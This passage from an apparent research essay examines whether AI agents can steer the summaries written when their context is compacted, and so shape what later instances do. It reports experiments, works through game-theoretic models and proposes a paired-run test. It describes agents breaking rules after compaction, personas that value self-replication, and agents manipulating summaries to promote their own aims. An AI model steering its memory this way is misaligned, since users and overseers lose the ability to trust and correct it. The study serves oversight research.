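| Summarizer | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% | 60% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% | 9% |
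| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% | 53% |
| Average | 55% | 38% | 29% | 41% |

The summarizer has a larger effect on violations than the agent does. Average violation rates range from 9% to 60% across summarizers and from 29% to 55% across agents. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summarizer and not on the agent, but the agent seems to matter as well. When DeepSeek wrote the summaries, DeepSeek as the agent broke the rule in 14 of 15 tests, while Claude broke it in 5.

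Chen's experiment shows that two summarizers can treat the same kind of item very differently, even though models largely agree about what matters in finished documents. It doesn't measure steering, because the agents in the table only made the decision after compaction, and Chen did not compare earlier histories written by different agents. The rules also came from the company rather than the agent.

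If GLM nearly always keeps a rule, the agent's writing can't do much to change whether the rule survives. But GLM might keep the agent's suggestions just as reliably. A developer who chose GLM because it keeps rules would need a separate test, using two versions of the agent's report, to learn how easily the agent can influence it.

A developer can also set the summarizer's priorities by stating what the summary is for. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Interpreting at Write Time*, tried this with records of a company's dealings with a client. A 15% discount, for example, is a loss of margin from a financial point of view, but it may be a sign of trust to someone managing the relationship. Five models wrote summaries under three kinds of instruction:

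- **Facts only.** The model recorded what happened, who was involved and any figures, without interpreting them.
- **All goals together.** The model wrote one summary covering finance, risk, the relationship and competition.
- **One summary per goal.** The model wrote four summaries, and the reader received all of them.

The same models then answered questions using only these summaries, and GPT-5 mini scored the answers from 1 to 5. Answers based on the four separate summaries averaged 3.97, compared with 3.68 for the facts-only summary and 3.34 for the combined summary. The four summaries together had four times the length allowance of the facts-only one. After Sadowski and Chudziak adjusted for answer length, the overall difference between the four separate summaries and the facts-only summary was no longer statistically significant.

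The stated purpose changed what a reader could recover from the summary. Summaries written for one goal scored 3.68 on questions about that goal, while summaries written for the other three goals scored 3.15. The facts-only summary scored higher than both on the same questions, at 3.93.

A summary's purpose should limit the agent's influence when it is narrow enough to make some of what the agent emphasized irrelevant. For instance, a summary of the billing session for a security review should include the migration only if it affects security. Compaction is usually meant to help the next instance continue the work, which limits the agent's influence much less because the agent's view of the next step is relevant.

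The facts-only instruction seems more likely to limit framing. A summarizer that followed it would be unlikely to repeat that the migration is "the main open task". It could still report that the agent recommended the migration, since that is a fact about the session. The summary would probably lose useful interpretation, however, as the facts-only summary scored 2.97 for completeness, compared with 3.45 for the four separate summaries.

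But the study was small, with ten questions about two short sets of events. The events came from structured records, and no agent was trying to explain them, so the study can't show how well a facts-only summarizer would resist an agent's account.

### How the length of the summary matters

A shorter summary gives the agent less space for an aim, the reasons for it and a plan, and anything the agent adds must displace something else. This competition for space can be strong. Chen found that when the length limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that preserved the company's rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%.

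The agent's emphasis can also matter more when space is limited, because calling the migration important may determine whether the summarizer includes it. With unlimited space, the summarizer could include it either way.

A simple calculation shows the effect. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, calling a constraint important roughly doubled or tripled the odds that a summarizer kept it. If an item normally survives with probability *P*, and emphasis multiplies its odds by *k*, the new probability is

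P′ = kP / (1 − P + kP)

Suppose that emphasis doubles the odds, so *k* = 2. Applied to the survival rates that Chen found, this gives:

| Length limit | Without emphasis | With emphasis | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 words | 88% | 94% | 6 points |
| 15 words | 23% | 37% | 14 points |

The gain would be largest, at about 17 points, for an item that normally survives 41% of the time. It would be smaller under a limit so tight that almost nothing survived. The calculation combines results from different models and assumes that emphasis works equally well at every length, which nobody has tested. Both sets of results also concern rules given to the agent, and the agent's own suggestions may have different effects.

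A tight length limit restricts how much the agent can add to the summary, but it may increase the agent's influence over borderline items. It also removes rules that the user or company wanted to keep, so the shortest summary is not necessarily the safest.

Compacting earlier is another way to reduce competition for space. When Wang and colleagues varied history length from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, summary length changed little. In the tool-use scenario, retention of the user's constraints reached about 90% with the shortest histories and fell as the histories grew. If nearly everything survived, emphasis could matter less, but the agent's suggestions would survive too. Compacting earlier also means that a long session is compacted more times, and Wang and colleagues did not measure the combined effect.

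### Provenance labels and tool records

A provenance label marks whether the user, a tool or the agent asserted an item. It leaves the agent's text in place but weakens premise 4 by giving later instances a reason not to act on everything they read. They are much less likely to read "agent's suggestion, not approved by user: move to newer library" as an assignment than "move to newer library" alone.

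The evidence that models respect such labels is mixed. In the campsite example, a note that the user had not accepted the suggestion made only two of the three agents ask before booking. Chen tested a different kind of label on rules that the software copied word for word into the context after each compaction. This copying, called constraint pinning, prevented every violation in the main tests. In a harder test, a later message falsely claimed to come from the operator and to replace the rule. Agents broke the rule in 17% of these tests without the label, and in 10% when a label marked the rule as the operator's and said that nothing in the conversation could override it. With 60 tests in each condition, the difference is about four cases, which could be chance.

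According to Chen, the remaining failures occur because the label and the false claim both reach the model as text, and the model has to judge which one to believe. A more reliable system would check authority outside the text, for example by letting only the operator's own software change the rule.

Labels also can't restore information that the summarizer has dropped. Chen tried labeling outside content as untrusted, a common defense against hidden instructions. After ordinary compaction, agents broke the rule in 43% of tests with these labels and 40% without them, because the summarizer had often dropped the rule.

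The labels also have to be correct. If the summarizer assigns them, it can mislabel the agent's suggestion as the user's wish. Software could instead copy the labels from the history, where every message already has a role (Bolin lists system, developer, user and assistant, in decreasing order of priority). But one sentence in a summary may draw on several messages, and the software can't identify them unless the summarizer records which ones it used.

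A message's role shows how its text entered the conversation, but not always who wrote it. Codex, for example, places instructions gathered from several sources under the user role, along with a description of the working folder. A label meant to show that text has the user's authority would need to record where the text originally came from.

Developers can also check the agent's account against the tool records. If the agent reports that all twelve tests pass, software can look for a test log that confirms it. This weakens premise 3 slightly, because an agent that gives a flattering but false description may be caught. The agent keeps most of its freedom, however, because the argument concerns choices between equally accurate reports, and both reports in the billing example would pass the check.

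The comparison could still help the summarizer label the phrase "the main open task" as the agent's opinion, since no test result shows how important the migration is and the user never requested it. But deleting every statement without a supporting tool record would be a mistake. The agent's explanation of why the rounding problem occurs might be the most useful thing it wrote, even though no single log proves it. Checking also requires someone to keep the records and a model or program to reread them, which reduces the savings from compaction.

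The next instance's training can also limit a summary's effect. Chen found that compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for ordinary company policies, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for safety rules that models often follow without being told. A model trained not to disclose personal data may refuse even if the summary omits the rule. Training is less likely to give it a firm preference about which software library a company should use, so the agent's account could have more effect there.

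### A summarizer that expects steering

If the summarizer knows that the agent tends to exaggerate, should it ignore the agent's emphasis? *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a similar problem, in which an informed party sends a message that the other party can't verify and that doesn't directly affect either party's payoff.

In a standard example of Crawford and Sobel's model, an item's importance to the user is θ, which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The agent observes θ and describes the item. The summarizer sees only the description and uses it to choose how much prominence to give the item. The summarizer's ideal prominence is θ, and the agent's is θ + *b*, where *b* is the agent's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual prominence and its ideal.

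If both sides understand the situation and respond as well as they can, the agent's descriptions can distinguish at most *N* levels of importance, where *N* is the largest whole number satisfying

2N(N − 1)b < 1

| Agent's bias (*b*) | Levels of importance the agent can communicate |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 |

With a bias of 0.10, the agent describes everything above 0.3 as important. The summarizer accounts for this by treating "important" as meaning 0.65, the average of the values from 0.3 to 1, and gives other items a prominence of 0.15. The agent has no reason to call everything important. For an item worth 0.2, its target prominence is 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65. With a bias of at least 0.25, this balance no longer holds and the descriptions carry no information about importance.

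The summarizer should discount emphasis from a slightly biased agent and ignore it from a very biased one. An extreme example of a very biased agent is one that wants an item to be as prominent as possible in memory, however little the item matters. When emphasis is informative, the summarizer can learn from it only by responding to it, which gives the agent influence. Removing that influence completely would mean giving up the information.

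*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) models a sender who must commit to a way of producing information before learning the facts. An agent is in a similar position if its habits stay the same across many sessions, or if it must choose which tests to run before it knows the results. In this analogy, the summarizer knows the method and interprets the results correctly.

The example of a prosecutor and a judge in "Bayesian Persuasion" also applies to the migration. Suppose a migration is needed in 30% of sessions, and the summarizer lists it only when it is at least 50% likely to be needed. Without any information from the agent, the summarizer never lists it. If the agent always reveals the truth, the summarizer lists it in 30% of sessions.

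The agent can do better by recommending the migration whenever it is needed and in three sevenths of the sessions when it is not. It then recommends the migration in 60% of sessions (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6). Half of those recommendations are correct, so the summarizer lists the migration every time the agent recommends it. The agent has doubled how often the migration is listed, from 30% to 60% of sessions, without deceiving the summarizer about how it decides when to recommend it.

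The agent's influence is still limited because the summarizer's average estimate across all sessions has to remain at 30%. The agent can raise the estimate in some sessions only by lowering it in others. If the summarizer listed the migration only when its estimate was at least 90%, the agent could get it listed in at most 0.3/0.9, or about 33%, of sessions. However, when the agent is honest but its information is uncertain, a higher threshold would make the summarizer leave out some migrations that were probably needed.

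Both models assume much more understanding than a real summarizer is likely to have. Language models could recognize spin in medical abstracts and still let it affect their ratings, so telling a summarizer to expect exaggeration may not make it discount the agent's claims by the right amount. The agent, in turn, may not know what the summarizer requires before listing an item. A developer could estimate the agent's bias by checking how often the things it called important mattered in later sessions, but that estimate would become less useful if the agent's habits changed.

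Discounting also affects an agent's honest warnings. If an agent has often exaggerated the need for new libraries, a summarizer that discounts its claims may leave out its warning that the workaround could fail on large invoices. The user would want to keep that warning, though there may be no test result to support it yet.

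## Unintended, learned and deliberate steering

An agent may keep exaggerating the need for a new library for one of several reasons. It may overestimate the old library's problems. Training may have given it a style of writing that summarizers tend to preserve. Or it may write its reports to get later instances to carry out the migration. The summary could look the same in each case, but the remedy would differ. For example, better evidence would help an agent that is mistaken but would do little about one that already has the facts.

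### Unintended steering

An agent steers a summary unintentionally when it stresses whatever it has been working on or something it wrongly believes. This requires only that the agent's text reflect its focus and errors and that the summarizer carry them into the summary. Seth Herd argues more broadly in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that language models with memory will accumulate new beliefs and behaviors, which may change how aligned they are in practice.

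In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how far an honest mistake can spread in a memory that a model writes for itself. The memory began with ten records of a figure for an invented company, some with one digit wrong. At each of 150 steps, the software drew eight records at random, asked the model for the figure, and added the answer as a new record. It never deleted anything. The model had no other source for the figure, and no attacker interfered.

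In 15 runs with five fairly small models, nine of the ten starting records were false. Eight runs largely recovered, ending with at most 31% false records, while the other seven ended with between 51% and 99.4%. The maximum possible was 99.4%, because the one true starting record always remained among the final 160. In a larger set of 220 runs, 39 ended mostly true, 173 ended mostly false, and 8 fell in between. Bigger models did no better, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with a mostly false memory in all 20 of its runs.

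The runs split this way because a model was more likely to give a false answer when more of the records it had just read were false, so each error made the next one more likely. A simulated reader that gave false answers at a fixed rate, regardless of what it read, often ended in the middle.

The problem also occurred when memories started with one false record in ten, rather than the extreme case of nine. With one false record in ten, the share of memories that went bad was 50 percentage points lower when the software retrieved records by similarity instead of at random, so at least half must have gone bad under random retrieval.

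The model wrote this memory itself, so only part of the result carries over to an external summarizer. The copying could carry over, because a separate model has no reason to leave out a false belief that the agent repeats from memory if nothing in the history contradicts it. The summarizer's own knowledge may help with public facts. In a version of the experiment that used real facts, models copied a unanimous false record 71% of the time where their knowledge of the facts was weakest and 41% where it was strongest. But training does not teach a summarizer why a particular company's billing software rounds amounts inconsistently.

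False records are less likely to accumulate and outnumber true ones in ordinary compaction, because each summary replaces the last one. A working agent can also open the file and check, which the model in the experiment could not do. The 99.4% figure is therefore a poor guide to ordinary compaction. It is more relevant to long-term memory that only grows, and to claims that no tool result can settle.

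Some of the remedies that Chen and colleagues tested also bear on external summarizers. One was a gate that admitted a new record only if it agreed with the existing ones. It raised the share of false records to 99.3% with every model because it kept out corrections. An external summarizer that judges new text by its consistency with the old summary could make the same mistake, even if it is independent of the agent. Adding verified records helped more when they came early. 20% of memories went bad when the verified records came first, 40% when the same number came last, and 47% when there were none.

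In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) studied a setup closer to an external summarizer, because a separate model call read a finished session and wrote a lesson from it as the memory entry. Each of 256 invented tasks offered two tools, one that had succeeded in 80 to 93% of its past runs and one that had succeeded in 50 to 70%. In the session, a scripted agent chose the better tool for a sound reason, and the tool worked or failed by chance. A fresh instance of the model that wrote the lesson then saw the full record of past runs, the latest result and one memory item, and chose a tool for the next run.

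After a chance failure, instances given the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for instances given an irrelevant note instead. Both groups had the same evidence, so the difference comes from the lesson. The effect was much smaller when the record stated that failures were independent of each other. Without that statement, avoiding a tool that has just failed is more reasonable. Six of the eleven models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, clearly showed the effect, while any effect was small for the Claude and GPT models tested.

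The scripted agent in this study did not emphasize anything. The distortion came from chance and from the lesson writer. After a failure, the writer's instructions asked for recovery procedures, which implied that something needed to change. When Nakayashiki used the same instruction after successes and failures and allowed the writer to report that no change was needed, the rate fell from 11.6% to 3.1%. So a separate writer can turn an accurate history into misleading advice even if the agent has no influence over the wording. An agent that drew the wrong lesson in its own report could make this worse, but the study did not test that.

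### Learned steering

Suppose a developer trains an agent by reinforcement learning on tasks so long that a summarizer has to compact the history partway through. The summarizer stays the same throughout, and the agent gets a reward if it completes the task. The agent can write down an important finding in style A or style B. The summarizer keeps the finding with probability *a* in style A and *b* in style B. The agent later completes the task with probability *u* if the summary includes the finding, and *v* if it does not. The advantage of style A is then

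[au + (1 − a)v] − [bu + (1 − b)v] = (a − b)(u − v)

If *a* is 0.8, *b* is 0.5, *u* is 0.9 and *v* is 0.6, style A leads to success 9 percentage points more often, so training would gradually make it more common. This would not require the agent to want any information to survive in the summary, or even to know that a summarizer exists.

This is a prediction based on how reinforcement learning works, and it holds only if the reward reaches outputs from before the compaction. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay about agents that keep learning after release, gives some indirect support. It argues that such agents will drift toward whatever succeeds in their jobs, much as people who work in sales often become better at manipulating others. It cites an experiment that trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI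 writing, so training can shape an agent's text to suit a particular reader. The essay also warns that an agent that learns from a fixed monitor's scores is in effect training to get past the monitor. A summarizer gives no scores, but the agent gets similar feedback from whether the task succeeds after compaction.

In the formula, an opinion that makes no difference to the task has *u* equal to *v*, so training gives the agent no direct reason to preserve it. However, an agent that has learned to end its reports with the finding it will need next might start ending them with its own preferences too. The library migration would then get the same treatment as a real unfinished task.

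If an agent has learned to steer in this way, the effect should weaken when the developer changes the summarizer. Training with several summarizers would prevent the agent from adapting to the quirks of one, though it might still learn habits that work on most of them, since models largely keep the same information. Developers may not want to remove all of this learned behavior, because much of what the agent would learn is how to write clear notes.

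### Deliberate steering

To steer later sessions deliberately, an agent must have a goal that extends beyond the current episode, know that a summary will be written, have some idea of what the summarizer will keep, and be willing to steer. Knowing about the summary is easy because some software warns the agent before compaction. The agent can also roughly predict what the summarizer will keep from what it would keep itself. So how likely deliberate steering is depends mostly on whether the agent has such a goal and is willing to act on it.

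Alex Mallen, who wrote Redwood Research's essay on the spread of values through memory, argues that the goal of long-term influence could become more common, since an instance that has it has a reason to pass it on. Even if such instances are rare, their values are the most likely to appear in what later instances read, and many such values are dangerous. Mallen adds that developers may block accidental spread because it causes visible problems, whereas an agent that spreads its values on purpose would try to get around the countermeasures. Audits before release could also miss the problem, since auditors can't easily reproduce months of memories that build on one another.

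*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes cases that fit the argument, in which chatbot personas persuaded users to post text online that helps other people call up the same persona. According to the essay, the personas in documented cases valued self-preservation or self-replication. But people are more likely to notice and document such personas than dull ones, and the text spread because users chose to pass it on.

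The main objection to Mallen's argument is that selection among text memories is weaker than training and tends to have more benign results. Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights over a great many trials. A text memory doesn't change the weights, so it has to influence a model whose training may push the other way. If training didn't produce power-seeking values, weaker selection after release is unlikely to do so. Selecting entries by their results six months later also allows only a few rounds of selection, and entries that produce good results within days would spread much faster. On this view, memory is more likely to spread careless work or tricks for getting good scores than plans for gaining power. The objection is weaker if a developer worked hard to prevent scheming in training but did nothing about it afterward.

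Mallen replies that he expects dangerous aims to appear because of particular events, such as an unusually ambitious task or a long period of reflection, rather than because selection can easily find them. He also thinks that deployment encourages long-term planning more than training does. Almost nothing an agent does in a training episode affects the world afterward, but its work in deployment remains, and later instances can continue or undo it. Mallen agrees that a good result from training lowers the risk from memory, but he doesn't think it lowers that risk enough to make scheming that starts in training the larger danger.

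Both sides can accept that an agent will think about the long term more naturally in deployment. They disagree about whether text can turn that thinking into scheming in a model not otherwise inclined to scheme. For plain-text summaries written by an external model, the objection seems the stronger argument, because Mallen's example involves a memory that the agent writes itself and humans can't read. An aim can pass through an external summary only if the other model includes it and the next instance adopts it, and any user who looks at the summary can read it.

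When he wrote the essay, Mallen knew of no clear example of such spread. A later post, Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, gives the example of a period when Grok, xAI's chatbot, often called itself MechaHitler on X. It also mentions that researcher Ryan Greenblatt has sometimes seen milder analogues in his work with Claude. The Grok case shows that an odd trait can spread after release, but the trait spread through public posts, and nothing suggests that Grok planned this. Neither the Grok case nor Greenblatt's observations involved an agent steering a summarizer.

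The same post describes spread during deployment as the most plausible way for an AI to become consistently hostile in the near future. It calls this "quite unlikely right now", because current models are too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning, but predicts that those barriers will weaken. It also says that a lack of past attempts is not very reassuring, because an agent may not try without a good opportunity.

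### Honest emphasis and manipulation

Deliberate steering can be honest. Suppose a user tells an agent to ask before deleting anything, and shortly before compaction the agent repeats the rule so that the summary will include it. This is deliberate steering because the agent knows about the summary, has some idea of what the summarizer keeps, and chooses its words to affect the result. Most users would still be glad that the agent repeated the rule.

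Two questions help to separate this from manipulation. Would the agent state its reason for the emphasis? And would the user accept that reason? The agent could easily write, "I am repeating this rule so that the summary keeps it," and the user, who made the rule, would have no objection. The answer can change even when the wording stays the same:

- The user withdrew the rule an hour ago, but the agent goes on repeating it because it thinks the rule was wise. It might say so openly, but the user would not accept the reason.
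- The agent made up the rule itself, for example that no later instance may remove the rounding workaround. The user might well accept this if asked, so the agent should present it as a proposal.
- The rule is real and still applies, but the agent repeats it mainly because it blocks a change that the agent dislikes. If the agent would hide that reason, the emphasis is manipulative even though every word is true.

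The last case would produce the same summary as the honest one, so nobody could tell them apart by reading the memory. The library migration is easier to judge. If the agent writes that it put the migration last because it would like the next session to start there, the user can refuse. An agent that would put the migration last only if it didn't have to explain why is relying on the user not to notice.

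A well-meaning agent can act on the questions by writing its reason for emphasizing something next to the emphasis. The summarizer can then check a claim such as "the user required this" against the user's messages. The questions are much less useful for catching a dishonest agent, which can invent a reason. They also don't fit unintended or learned steering well, because an agent with a trained habit may have no reason to give, or may give a plausible one that is wrong.

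### A test with paired runs

An agent's behavior may be better evidence than its explanations. A researcher could run the same agent on the same task many times, changing only one sentence in its instructions. Depending on the version, the agent learns that its full history will remain available, that it will write a summary itself, or that a different model will write one. Scorers who don't know which version they are reading then review the agent's outputs from before any compaction. They record how often the agent repeats an item, whether it ends a report with it, and whether it calls it important.

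The three routes predict different results.

| Route | Effect of telling the agent that another model will summarize | Items it stresses |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended | Little or none | Recent work and mistaken beliefs |
| Learned | Little, unless training included similar notices | Whatever helped in training, and perhaps similar items |
| Deliberate | Emphasis changes | Whatever the agent wants later instances to act on |

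More emphasis would not be a sign of scheming by itself. A helpful agent that expects a stranger to summarize its work has good reason to write more clearly. The researcher should therefore compare the agent's own optional suggestions with the user's rules. If *e* is the average emphasis score, the comparison is

D = (e_own,other − e_own,full) − (e_user,other − e_user,full)

"Own" and "user" show whose item it is, "other" means the agent expects another model to summarize, and "full" means it expects the history to remain. Generally better note-taking would raise both differences and leave *D* near zero. A positive *D* would mean the agent promotes its own ideas in particular. Even this could be innocent, because the agent might assume that any summarizer will keep the user's rules and that its own suggestions need more help to be kept.

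To help settle this, the researcher could also tell half of the agents that the summary will be deleted when the task ends, and the other half that later sessions will read it. An agent that cares only about the current task has the same reasons to emphasize the migration in both cases. If agents promote the migration only when told that later sessions will read the summary, they are trying to influence those sessions. That could still be ordinary helpfulness, so the researcher would also have to check whether the agents state their reason and whether the user would accept it.

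Nakayashiki's study is a good model for the design. The instances in its main comparisons had the same evidence and differed only in one memory item, and Nakayashiki published the full protocol before collecting the data. Chen and colleagues' work on false records shows why the runs should be in pairs. Their runs with the same random seed tended to turn out alike, so 45 runs gave only about as much information as 12 independent ones, but comparisons between runs with the same seed lost far less information.

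Rare aims would still be hard to detect. If an aim arises in one session out of 20 and raises the emphasis score by 0.4 in that session, the average rise is only 0.02. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.5, a researcher would need about 4,900 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that rise. Giving the agent an aim at the start would require far fewer runs, but it would test whether the agent can steer a summarizer, not whether it tends to. A related difficulty, according to Mallen, is that nobody yet knows how to build a realistic test model that is mostly aligned and schemes only occasionally. A capable agent might also recognize the experiment and write more neutrally than usual, so a result near zero would be weaker evidence than a clear positive one.
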